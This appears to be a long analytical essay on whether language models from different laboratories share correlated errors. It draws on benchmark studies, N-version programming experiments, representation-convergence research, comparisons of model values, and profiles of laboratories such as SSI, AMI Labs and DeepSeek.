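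Spiro's method inflates the correlations that look like the strongest evidence in this field. If two perfect forecasters answered 100 questions about fair coins, both would say 50% every time. Both would have an error of −0.5 whenever a coin landed on "yes" and +0.5 whenever it landed on "no". Their errors would correlate perfectly, though neither could have done better. Subtracting the same outcome from every forecast adds the unpredictable part of that outcome to every forecaster's error. The résumé test has a similar weakness, because Kim and colleagues subtracted the same human rating from both models' ratings. If the human rater was too harsh on an applicant, both models seem too generous.

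Spiro notes that errors among human forecasters typically correlate at only 0.1 to 0.3. That range comes from earlier research, not from people answering these 568 questions, so it is a rough guide at best. It is more telling that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points. Bad luck would not normally push three forecasters so far in one direction over hundreds of questions, although it could if the questions were about related events.

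### Allowing for hard questions

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) makes the main objection to these studies, arguing that they used too simple a baseline (or null model) for how often independent models would agree. The critics are not hostile to the idea of monoculture, since Nikhil Garg had worked on Kim and colleagues' study and Manish Raghavan co-wrote the 2021 paper on algorithmic monoculture.

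Suppose two models each answer 80% of a test correctly. If all the questions are equally hard and the models are independent, the chance that they are both right or both wrong on a question is:

0.80 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.68

Now suppose that half the questions are easy, so that each model gets 98% of them right, and half are hard, so that each gets 62% right. Both models still score 80% overall, and neither model's luck on any question affects the other's. The expected agreement becomes:

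- **Easy questions:** 0.98 × 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.02 ≈ 0.961
- **Hard questions:** 0.62 × 0.62 + 0.38 × 0.38 ≈ 0.529
- **Whole test:** (0.961 + 0.529) / 2 ≈ 0.745

The models have only the test in common, but a researcher who expected 68% agreement and found 74.5% might conclude that the models themselves were alike.

Kim and colleagues' measure avoids this problem because it counts only questions that both models got wrong. But it assumes that the wrong options are equally tempting, which is rarely true on real exams. If three quarters of mistaken answers go to one tempting option and the rest are split evenly between the other two, independent models will choose the same wrong option about 59% of the time, close to the 60% that Kim and colleagues found on HELM. Answers to the real questions may not be this lopsided, but the example shows that tempting options could in principle account for the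 whole result. Kim and colleagues acknowledged that their measure does not account for such differences between questions and answers.

To allow for difficulty, Jo and colleagues borrowed a method from educational testing called item response theory:

P(model answers correctly) = Φ(a × θ + d)

Here θ is the model's ability, d is how easy the question is, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function Φ converts the result into a probability. Jo and colleagues estimated these numbers from the leaderboard answers, treating each answer option as a separate item so that the method can account for tempting wrong options. They then subtracted the predicted probability from each model's actual response and checked whether the remainders for two models still rose and fell together.

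When the analysis treated all questions as equally difficult, most pairs of models on both leaderboards were strongly correlated, as in the earlier studies. When difficulty could vary, the correlations shrank substantially, and some strongly positive ones became slightly negative. This suggests that much of the apparent resemblance between models came from differences in how difficult the questions were.

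This is a serious objection to the claim that laboratories have built models with the same peculiar flaws. It matters less to a customer who needs a backup, because the models still fail together more often. In the example, if all the questions were equally hard, two models with independent errors would both fail on 4% of them. With a mix of easy and hard questions, they both fail on 7.2%, a correlation of about 0.2 between their failures, even though they share no flaw.

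When two systems mistranslate the same hospital leaflet, the right remedy depends on the cause. If the leaflet's sentence about the dose is ambiguous, a third system from another laboratory will probably struggle too, and the hospital needs a human translator or a better leaflet. If both systems learned from the same faulty medical dictionary, a system that never used it could catch the mistake.

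### When all the models are alike

Correcting for question difficulty can hide similarities between models. Nobody knows in advance how hard a question is for a language model, so Jo and colleagues had to infer it from how many models got the question wrong. If every translation system in a study used the same faulty dictionary, they would all fail on the same leaflets. The method would classify those leaflets as hard and detect no resemblance between the systems. Only a system that used a different dictionary and translated the leaflets without trouble could show that the dictionary was at fault.

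Jo and colleagues showed that this happens with real models. When they analysed only OpenAI's models on HELM, the models' results appeared almost uncorrelated after accounting for question difficulty, although the models probably share architectures and training data. Correlations among the OpenAI models emerged as they added other companies' models to the analysis.

A second experiment used simpler programs that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Forty of them were random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. The forests seemed unrelated when Jo and colleagues analysed them alone, but strongly related once the analysis included 17 programs of other kinds and 25 artificial "models" that were right at random. Adding such artificial models can reveal a resemblance, but it can also exaggerate one. The artificial models are as likely to be right on one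 question as on any other, so they push the method towards treating all questions as equally hard. The method then attributes the forests' agreement to a resemblance between them rather than to the difficulty of the questions.

The choice of baseline can also decide the result in advance. Jo and colleagues prove that for any pattern of agreement, some baseline explains it completely. At the extreme, a baseline could specify which models will fail each question, leaving no agreement to explain. Even with less extreme baselines, the remaining correlations on both leaderboards fell towards zero as the researchers allowed for more kinds of ability. A researcher therefore has to decide beforehand which causes of agreement to set aside. Jo and colleagues recommend choosing several reasonable baselines and reporting whether the conclusion holds under all of them.

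They followed this advice by allowing for two kinds of ability instead of one. The models on the Hugging Face leaderboard then formed two clusters, which seemed to match who had built the models and which family they belonged to, rather than strengths in different subjects. Jo and colleagues conclude that some monoculture exists there. Many models on the leaderboard are adaptations of the same few base models, so this is better evidence of resemblance within families than between laboratories.

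On HELM, the more relevant leaderboard, models differed along a single dimension, which closely followed overall accuracy. This could mean that only model ability and question difficulty affect the results, or that the companies' models are so alike that the data contain no contrasting model to reveal what they share. Jo and colleagues say they cannot tell which explanation is correct.

### A comparison of newer models

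In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) examined 38 newer models, including versions of GPT-5.6 and Grok. They looked for what distinguishes pairs of models that often fail together from pairs that rarely do.

They collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much structure two models' answers had in common. A compression program shortens a text by exploiting its patterns, so two texts with the same patterns take up less space together than separately. If C is the compressed length, the distance between texts x and y is:

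distance = (C(x and y together) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / the larger of C(x) and C(y)

If two answers compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and to 700 together, the distance is (700 − 400)/500, or 0.6. Some of this distance reflects only which characters each model uses, such as frequent bullet points. Tieman and Markou therefore shuffled each answer's bytes 20 times, measured the distances again, and removed the part of the original distance that the shuffled texts could predict. The remaining distance depended on how the models ordered their text.

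The 38 models then answered questions from ten benchmark families, including AIME, GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, five times each. For each pair, the researchers calculated how often both models gave the same wrong answer when at least one was wrong, and corrected for chance as CAPA does. The corrected rate averaged 0.167 for pairs with the most similar structure and 0.086 for pairs with the least similar structure.

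The rank correlation between structural distance and shared failure was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122) after allowing for accuracy and similarity of meaning. It was negative for all ten benchmark families, though six of the separate estimates were too uncertain to rule out zero. This correlation leaves most of the variation between pairs unexplained. The result also depends on the scrambling step. Without it, pairs with more distant texts failed together slightly more often, so a customer who chose models simply because their answers looked different could end up with a worse backup.

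Similarity of meaning, which Jiang and colleagues had measured, did not help predict the excess. It was 0.141 for the pairs of models whose answers were closest in meaning and 0.139 for those furthest apart. Even if models write the same metaphors about time, that is weak evidence that they will fail on the same science questions.

Tieman and Markou's baseline addresses part of Jo and colleagues' objection by estimating how tempting each wrong answer is from the mistakes of the other 36 models. But it predicts how often both models in a pair will be wrong by multiplying their overall error rates, as the 68% calculation does, so it ignores differences in difficulty between questions. Those differences could explain why even the most dissimilar pairs failed together more often than expected. They are less likely to explain the difference between similar and dissimilar pairs, because nearly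 all pairs faced the same questions and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for accuracy.

The study is observational, and nobody has yet tested whether a team of models chosen for their structural distance makes fewer joint mistakes. It also compares models without the tools and memory that agents use, and adding these could make the models' failures more or less alike.

### Why the cause remains unknown

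Together, these studies show that models from different laboratories often give the same wrong answer, much more often than they would by guessing at random. Anyone who uses one laboratory's model to check another's should expect shared errors and measure how often they occur in their own cases. The studies do not show that the leading laboratories' models share more errors than question difficulty can explain.

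Even a firm answer to that question would not show which shared input was responsible. The effect of a shared company, for instance, combines everything two models from one laboratory have in common, including data, staff, training recipe and contractors. The causes are even harder to separate between companies, because outsiders don't know how much training text or contract work two laboratories share. They therefore can't check whether pairs that share more also make more of the same mistakes. They also can't compare the leading models with a similar group that did not use transformers or the public web, because no such group exists.

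A question's difficulty can itself result from what the models share. A question may be hard for every model because it requires intricate reasoning, or because the web pages they all trained on contain a popular misconception. Adjusting for difficulty removes both effects from the results, even though the misconception is a shared input that might make different laboratories' models fail together. Without the adjustment, researchers count failures caused by intricate reasoning as evidence that the models are alike.

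Spiro suggests three reasons for the models' shared forecasting errors: overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback, and similar architecture. His study can't separate them, but he does offer a hint that the data matters. Before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters on Metaculus overestimated the chance of "yes" on technology questions by 25 percentage points, and the models' average overestimate was also 25 points. Across five subjects, the human and model biases had a correlation of 0.87. With so few subjects, and only 16 technology questions from that period, this could be a coincidence. If it isn't, the models may have learned some of their errors from human writing, which could happen even if their laboratories had never exchanged staff or ideas.

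Researchers could test such explanations by training several models that differ in only one ingredient, as Tang and colleagues did with small models in their study of subliminal learning. No laboratory has published such an experiment with frontier models, which are far more expensive to train.

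## Would teams that never communicated have converged anyway?

Nobody can afford to train dozens of frontier models for an experiment, but an experiment with student programmers costs less. In the early 1980s some engineers hoped to make critical systems safer through N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from one specification, a computer runs all the versions, and the system uses the majority's answer. Airbus already controlled the slats and flaps of its A310 with two separately written programs. Engineers usually calculated the benefit by assuming that such programs fail independently.

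### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They were told not to discuss the work with one another but could consult any textbook. Each program had to pass 200 test cases. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and checked the results against an older, heavily tested program.

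Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if the failures had been independent. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed at once. The count of shared failures was about 100 standard deviations above the expected one, far more than Knight and Leveson needed to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

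Contact between classmates doesn't explain this, because in a preliminary analysis every fault that several programs shared appeared at both universities. All 323 inputs that made one of the Virginia programs fail also made one of the Irvine programs fail.

Some of the shared mistakes came from gaps in mathematical knowledge. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different answer when a computer rounds the numbers. But programs with the same fault did not always fail on the same inputs. The cosine mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four programs, yet it made more than one of them fail on the same input only eight times. Faults that looked unrelated also sometimes caused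 two programs to fail on the same input.

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students argued that the study's programming was casual, its testing inadequate and its problem too small to allow much variety. In UCLA's own experiment, teams wrote six programs in six languages and removed 82 faults before final acceptance, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

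In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson answered that UCLA had counted identical faults rather than joint failures, and had published no test of independence. They added that UCLA's 64-page specification fixed so much of the design that the programs hardly differed. A later NASA-led study tested 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 inputs and also rejected independence. The reply gives one side of the dispute, but John Kelly, one of the critics, took part in the NASA study, so it is harder to blame the original result on careless methods.

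Using several programs still helped a great deal. Systems of three programs with majority voting failed on about 40 inputs per million on average, compared with 700 for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the three-program figure would have been about one. Results also varied widely around the average. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini point out in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001) that some three-program systems were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

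### Why separate teams fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed how programs can fail together even if their authors have no contact at all. Imagine all the programs that teams might write to one specification, and let t(x) be the share of them that fail on input x. Two separate teams are like two random draws from this collection, so both fail on that input with probability t(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives the probability of a joint failure:

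E[t²] = (E[t])² + Var(t)

Here E is the average over inputs, and Var(t), the variance, measures how much t differs between inputs. The first term is the prediction from independence. The variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally likely to make a randomly chosen program fail.

Suppose that one medical leaflet in ten is hard to translate, and that 10% of translation systems fail on each hard leaflet and none fail on the others. The average system fails on 1% of leaflets, so if failures were independent, two systems would both fail on 0.0001 of them. The true figure is 0.1 × 0.1², or 0.001, ten times as high. When one system fails, the leaflet must be hard, so the chance that the other system also fails rises from 1% to 10%. Jo and colleagues corrected for this effect of difficulty when they compared models' exam answers.

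Uneven difficulty matters most when failures must be extremely rare. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical examples, the average program fails on two inputs in 10,000, and the whole system must fail on fewer than one in a billion. A majority vote among five programs would achieve this if their failures were independent, but it takes seventeen with the spread of difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee assumed. If more than half of all possible programs fail on an input, adding voters makes a wrong result on that input more likely.

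The formula does not explain why an input is hard. Littlewood and colleagues note that t(x) depends on how people develop the software as well as on the problem. If every student had taken a good course on computer arithmetic, fewer would have compared cosines. The students never communicated about the task, but they worked from the same specification, used the same programming language and had presumably taken many of the same courses.

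### Can imposed differences beat independence?

Teams that use different methods may find different inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, therefore gave each method its own difficulty function. For one program written with method A and one with method B, the probability of a joint failure is:

E[t_A × t_B] = E[t_A] × E[t_B] + Cov(t_A, t_B)

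The covariance, Cov, is positive if the two methods tend to fail on the same inputs and negative if each tends to succeed where the other fails. Suppose one tenth of the leaflets are hard for laboratory A's transformer, and a different tenth are hard for the grammar rules that laboratory B's linguists wrote. Each system fails on 10% of its own hard leaflets and on no others, so it fails on 1% of all leaflets. If these failures were independent, both systems would fail on one leaflet in 10,000. But their hard leaflets don't overlap, so they never fail together, and the covariance is −0.0001, which cancels the first term.

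So imposed differences can make joint failures rarer than if the programs failed independently, but a developer can't tell from the theory which differences will. Airbus required different methods for the A320's flight-control software but did not rely on the benefit to get the aircraft certified. Estimating t for a single input takes many separately written programs, which almost no project can afford. Testing a finished pair is easier, but a developer needs about 46,000 test cases without a joint failure to be 99% confident that both programs fail together on fewer than one case in 10,000. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the far higher reliability that life-critical software needs.

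Different methods also can't supply information that is missing from shared data. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold ask whether a developer with one data set can train several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same case. Their proof of the limits relies on rare cases. Suppose one leaflet in 10,000 uses a particular abbreviation for a drug. A random collection of 10,000 leaflets has a 37% chance of not containing it, and then no system trained on the collection has any evidence of what it means. The chance falls to 5% with about 30,000 leaflets and to 0.1% with about 69,000. In general, reducing the probability of joint failure on such a case to γ can require data in proportion to log(1/γ).

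Other failures come from chance in training, such as the random starting weights, and training again on the same data can help with these. Cohen and colleagues prove this for "replicable" methods, which usually give the same prediction on a case when the data sample changes but the random choices do not. Suppose such a method gets a case wrong in 10% of runs, and a new sample changes its prediction at most 1% of the time. Then, for at least 90% of samples, five runs on the same sample have at most a 0.24% chance of all getting the case wrong. However, replicable methods need a lot of data, so giving each model its own share of the data is usually more efficient.

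These results concern yes-or-no classification, and the limit describes a worst case. Frontier laboratories also have their own data. But where they all depend on the same sparse public web data, a new architecture or another training run won't supply the missing information.

### Do neural networks converge on reality?

Neural networks can develop similar features even when they start from different random weights. Researchers have studied this since at least 2015, as *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) recounts. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed something much bolder, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks' representations become more alike as the networks grow larger and more capable, because they are all approaching the same statistical model of reality. A network's representation of a picture or sentence is the list of numbers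 it computes on the way to an answer.

Some of the evidence comes from captioned pictures. For each picture, researchers find the ten others that a vision network represents most similarly, and the ten captions that a language model represents most like that picture's caption. The score is the share of those ten captions that belong to the ten pictures, averaged over all the pictures. With 1,000 pictures, unrelated networks would score about 1%. Huh and colleagues found that better language models agreed more with vision networks, even though the language models had learned only from text. The highest scores were only about 16%, and the researchers left open whether the rest of the gap was noise or a real difference.

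Huh and colleagues argue that fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, so networks that can do more tasks have fewer ways to differ. They add that larger networks are better able to find the best representation, and that training tends to favour simple ones. None of this requires contact between laboratories. But they acknowledge that researchers' shared preferences and the available hardware might also have made networks more alike.

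*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons why larger networks can look more alike than they are. Scores that compare the overall structure of two representations rise by chance as networks use more numbers to represent each item. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers that could match by chance, and two 48-layer networks have 2,304.

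To measure the effect of chance, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that one network's pictures no longer corresponded to the other's captions, and recalculated the scores. They counted only similarity above the level that shuffled items typically reached. Most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. Items still had similar neighbours in different networks, but the distances between them did not match. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

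Some researchers find the general case for convergence much stronger. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence "already overwhelming", but says there is no consensus on what the representations are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) disputes that similar representations imply a single underlying reality, because some of the similarity may come from spurious correlations.

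Human brains did not learn from a laboratory's training data, but they are an imperfect comparison because people wrote the text that language models learn from. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) reasons that if brains share the common representation, whatever brings models closer to it should also make them more like brains. But a model could also come to resemble a brain by imitating people.

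The hypothesis could explain why different laboratories' models agree when they are right. It explains their shared errors less well, because a more accurate model of reality should remove them. Shared errors are better evidence of hard questions or common training data.

### Simultaneous discovery

People who work separately often make the same discovery. In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton argued that this is the normal pattern in science. He and Elinor Barber had examined 264 cases of multiple discovery, most of them with two discoverers. If Merton was right, another laboratory would probably have developed reasoning models had OpenAI not done so.

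People who make the same discovery at the same time may still have drawn on the same source. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace each arrived at natural selection, and both credited Thomas Malthus's essay on population. The number of simultaneous discoveries also depends on how broadly one describes each discovery. Two laboratories that train models to reason but reward them differently have made the same discovery if it is described as training models to reason, but perhaps not if the description includes the rewards.

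Secret research gives a cleaner comparison. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, devised a way to encrypt messages with a key that anyone may know. Three researchers at MIT published essentially the same method, now called RSA, in 1977, and GCHQ kept Cocks's work secret until 1997. The MIT researchers had no access to Cocks's solution, but they knew the same number theory. Generalising from this to AI is risky, because a problem in mathematics may have far fewer good solutions than the design of a model.

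### Separating the links from the problem

One way to measure the effect of the links between teams is to compare pairs that have a link with pairs that don't. Suppose groups A and B have no contact with each other, and each has its own difficulty function. On average, the extra joint failure among pairs from the same group is:

(E[t_A²] + E[t_B²]) / 2 − E[t_A × t_B] = E[(t_A − t_B)²] / 2

This part comes from belonging to the same group. The remaining covariance, between t_A and t_B, reflects the problem itself and anything both groups share.

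Knight and Leveson's programs came from two universities, which allows a rough version of this comparison. Their published counts imply that two programs from the same university failed together on an average of about 15 of the million inputs, and two from different universities on about 11. If the programs had failed independently, both averages would have been about 0.4. Most of the excess therefore did not come from sharing a university. A few unreliable programs dominate both averages, so the difference between 15 and 11 may be chance.

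No two frontier laboratories are as separate as those students. Two natural experiments each weaken one link between laboratories but leave others in place. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI do not compete with the American companies for staff, but they read the same papers, and Anthropic accuses both of training on Claude's answers. Huawei used its own chips but could read DeepSeek's published design.

A change in what laboratories may share could be more informative. Google DeepMind, for example, delays some papers by six months, so researchers could compare how soon rivals adopt those ideas with how soon they adopt the ones it publishes at once. If rivals adopted both equally fast, the ideas would probably be spreading by some means other than the papers. But DeepMind presumably delays the ideas it considers most valuable, and rivals are also most likely to be working on those already. Dated internal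 records could settle individual cases, such as how far Anthropic had got with reasoning models before it saw o1, but laboratories have little reason to publish them.

Language models have made Knight and Leveson's experiment easier to repeat. Shape of Code's blog post *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that people have begun using them to write many versions of a program from one specification. Researchers could collect hundreds of programs from each laboratory's model and estimate t(x) directly, which was impractical with human teams. They would need a new specification, because Knight and Leveson published theirs in full and every laboratory may have trained its model on it.

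The covariance between two laboratories' models would then show how well one could back up the other on that kind of task. But it would reflect both the difficulty of the problem and the effects of shared training data. Comparing the models with a group of human programmers would help separate the two. If most of the models' programs failed on an input but few of the humans' programs did, the difficulty of the problem alone would be an unlikely explanation, and researchers could look for something the laboratories have in common.

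## Where have laboratories stayed different, and what did it take?

Laboratories that draw on the same people, papers and chips can still differ in how well they use them to build models. Outsiders rarely see what a laboratory does differently, but they can estimate the benefit by comparing its models' scores with the compute it used.

### How much does a laboratory's own technique add?

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, made this comparison for 809 models that came out between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the multiple-choice test MMLU, and fitted this equation:

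ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

Here y is a model's score after a correction for guessing, so the left side is the log odds of a right answer. Ten times as much compute multiplies those odds by about 2.2, which would take a model from 50% to 69%. The period term is the same for all models from the same few months, so it captures techniques that spread through the whole field. The developer term, or "secret sauce", is the same for all of one company's models and covers anything the company does consistently well, such as preparing data or fine-tuning. The remainder is specific to each model.

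Raising 10 to the power of a developer's term divided by 0.79 converts the term into a compute multiplier. Microsoft's term of 1.41 gives a multiplier of about 60, meaning that a typical small developer would need about 60 times Microsoft's compute to get the same score.

Across all 809 models, compute explained 32% of the variation in scores and the developer explained about 14%. Nearly half was unexplained. Mertens and colleagues put the developer's share at 14 to 18% in their introduction, but their results range from 14 to 34%, depending on which models they include.

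Technique mattered much less at the frontier. The best early model in the data, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30.2%, and the best late model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 84.6%. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of Llama 2's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's to compute, which they round to 80 to 90%. GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2. By the equation, that increase alone would have raised the score to about 89%, above GPT-4.5's actual result.

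OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's compute, so the researchers relied on an outside estimate. The overall pattern held when they dropped the 16 models with such estimates. More seriously, they left out ten reasoning models, including o1, because they could not count the compute those models use while answering. When they included these models, progress at the frontier depended less on compute, so the main result probably understates how much a new technique can contribute.

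The developer terms for small models may overstate the developers' secret sauce. Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on text written by OpenAI's models. Nvidia made Minitron 4B, the most compute-efficient model in one of the study's comparisons, by cutting down a larger model and then training the result on the larger model's outputs. The compute that Mertens and colleagues assign to Minitron seems to cover only this last stage. Some of the apparent secret sauce may therefore be compute that went into a teacher model.

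The estimates imply that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each use compute roughly 9 to 13 times as efficiently as a small developer. The three figures are close together, as one would expect if the companies had converged, but they are too uncertain to distinguish any of the three statistically from a small developer. Among models from the same company, those at the 90th percentile turned compute into scores 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th, a wider gap than the one between the most and least efficient major developers.

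Even a precise estimate would not show which methods a laboratory used. Two laboratories could use quite different methods and still get the same score from the same compute, and their models could be good at different things.

### Is there a dimension called Claude?

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to look for such differences. This method finds weighted sums of benchmark scores that account for as much of the variation between models as possible. The first component accounted for about half of this variation. It gave similar positive weights to tests of science, coding and mathematics, so a model that does well on one tends to do well on the rest.

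Models score high on the second component if they are better at agent tasks than their general capability would suggest, and worse at vision and very hard mathematics. The component gives a weight of 0.42 to The Agent Company, a benchmark of simulated office work, and −0.26 to the hardest tier of FrontierMath. It is called "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, while the five lowest were all OpenAI's.

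The difference is plausible, because Claudiness fits Anthropic's well-known concentration on coding agents, but these data alone would not establish it. The author calls the component "borderline significant" because it is barely larger than the second component found in random numbers. Many models had no score on some tests, and the author filled the gaps with scores from the five most similar models, which could itself make one company's models look more alike. The newest Claude model in the top five dates from May 2025. When other researchers later tried to fit four skills to a larger table of scores, with only 6% of its cells filled, repeated runs gave different skills until the researchers added assumptions about which models ought to be better.

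The author's larger question is why one component explains so much. All the tests may draw on one underlying ability, in which case a laboratory can only raise all its scores together. Or the abilities may be separate, and laboratories pay to improve each of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. The author takes Claudiness as slight evidence for separate abilities, since Anthropic's work on agents did not make Claude exceptional at advanced mathematics. If that is right, laboratories could specialise, and their scores rise together mainly because they have chosen to compete on everything.

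### Values and character

Models differ more visibly when a question has no correct answer. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) started from 3,307 values that Claude had expressed in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation". They drew 150,000 random pairs and had AI models write requests that made the two values conflict. In one request, a user wants a paragraph without caveats telling a company's board that moving to cloud computing will definitely halve its IT costs.

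Twelve models answered the requests, five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, and one each from Google and xAI. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favours it), which the researchers used to score the answers automatically. They calculated the standard deviation of the scores for each of the two values and used the larger one as the measure of disagreement. If six models scored 6 and six scored 3, the standard deviation would be 1.5, the threshold for high disagreement.

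At least two models disagreed significantly on more than 220,000 of the 300,000 requests, and most of the models diverged on more than 70,000. Claude models consistently prioritised ethical responsibility, Gemini emphasised emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok favoured efficiency. Differences on other values, such as social equity, followed company lines less closely. OpenAI's o3 gave more flat refusals than any other model, while Claude models usually explained their refusals.

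The researchers designed the requests to provoke disagreement, so the counts don't show how often models differ in ordinary use. Claude models supplied the list of values, the scoring scales and about two thirds of the requests, and several of the researchers work at Anthropic. The study included only one model each from Google and xAI, so emotional depth could be a trait of Gemini 2.5 Pro rather than of Google's models.

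A company's models also don't all share its character equally. After removing near-duplicates, Zhang and colleagues had about 44,000 requests with high disagreement across all twelve models. They had another 26,000 on which OpenAI's five models disagreed with one another, although OpenAI's Model Spec is supposed to govern all five.

The researchers also had one model each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google judge whether 5,000 answers complied with that Model Spec. Any two of the models agreed on only 68 to 77% of the answers. Claude 4 Sonnet judged 48% non-compliant, and the other two about 36%. A customer can therefore get a second opinion on conduct from another laboratory's model, but that doesn't make the second model a good check on facts. Two translation systems might differ on whether to add a warning to a medical leaflet and still both get the dose wrong.

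### Safe Superintelligence

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has made the most deliberate attempt to stay separate from other laboratories. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Its only goal is to build a safe AI system that surpasses people at most intellectual tasks, and it planned to sell nothing before then, an approach it calls "scale in peace". In its first two years it published no research, and its website held little more than a mission statement and a recruitment page, according to *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

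SSI still depends on the same suppliers as other laboratories. It trained its systems on Google's TPUs, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, is an investor. On 27 July 2026 Nvidia announced that it would invest too and give SSI access to its new Vera Rubin computers. Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026) reports that Nvidia agreed only after SSI gave it "rare access" to its research. The two companies will also work together to improve Nvidia's chips. SSI expects to have ten times as much compute within a year.

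It is mostly unknown what SSI does differently. Sutskever says it works on overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions, according to The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера*. In August, rumours spread of a model that updates its own weights as it reads, whereas ordinary models stop learning once training ends. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported that investors were thought to be pressing for a product, and that one of them expected a first model within days. SSI does not appear to have released one since. Its approach is still untested in the market, so after two years of silence SSI could have a new method or a private version of the usual one.

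### Yann LeCun's world models

LeCun openly disagrees with the other laboratories. In a talk in Paris on 16 September 2026, he said that large language models were not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). His company, AMI Labs, is developing the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA) instead.

A language model learns to predict the next token. To train a JEPA model on video, developers hide part of the video. One network, the encoder, turns the visible part into a list of numbers and the hidden part into another, and a second network tries to predict the second list from the first:

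loss = distance between predictor(encoder(visible part)) and encoder(hidden part)

The model can therefore ignore unpredictable details, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree. But the loss would also be zero if the encoder gave every scene the same list of numbers, so developers have to add something to the training to keep the lists varied.

AMI Labs differs mainly in its training goal. The JEPA models that LeCun's former team published at Meta used transformers as their encoders and ran on the usual chips. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that investors have put $1.03 billion into AMI Labs. It adds that preprints from LeCun's circle in May supported the theory behind JEPA but found current models brittle. The Saudi newspaper Okaz reports that the company has announced neither a product nor a timetable, and that Michael Rabbat, one of its founders, says it is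 still in the research stage. As with SSI, the difference has lasted so far partly because customers have not yet had to choose between the company's approach and the usual one.

### Chinese laboratories

Chinese laboratories are separate from American ones for reasons they did not choose. American export rules have restricted their access to advanced chips since October 2022, and they recruit largely from a different pool of people. They share almost everything else with the American companies, including the transformer, published research, the public web and, if Anthropic's accusations are correct, Claude's answers.

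DeepSeek published the methods that helped it work with weaker chips, and Moonshot AI and Huawei both used its compressed attention cache in their own models. DeepSeek's ideas did well in the market, but they no longer set it apart once competitors used them.

It is also doubtful that scarcity made DeepSeek exceptionally efficient. Mertens and colleagues estimate that it used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as a small developer. This figure is the lowest of any major developer in their data and is statistically indistinguishable from no advantage. However, their data exclude R1, and their figures for the large American companies rest partly on guesses.

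### Other architectures

Some developers have tried to move away from the transformer itself. In 2024 the Israeli company AI21 Labs released Jamba, a language model that used Mamba for most of its layers and attention for one layer in eight. IBM and Nvidia have since released models with a similar mixture. Albert Gu, one of Mamba's inventors, co-founded Cartesia, which sells speech models. His design suits that market because speech models have to handle long recordings and respond quickly.

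In January 2025 MiniMax released a model in which seven of every eight layers used a form of attention that needs less computation. Nine months later its M2 model used full attention in every layer, because the company had found that more efficient forms did worse on complex reasoning in larger models and that the software for them was immature. Alibaba was replacing most of its full-attention layers at around the same time, so it is still unclear whether large models need full attention throughout. So far, developers of large language models have mostly used alternatives to full attention within a transformer, keeping enough full attention to protect performance.

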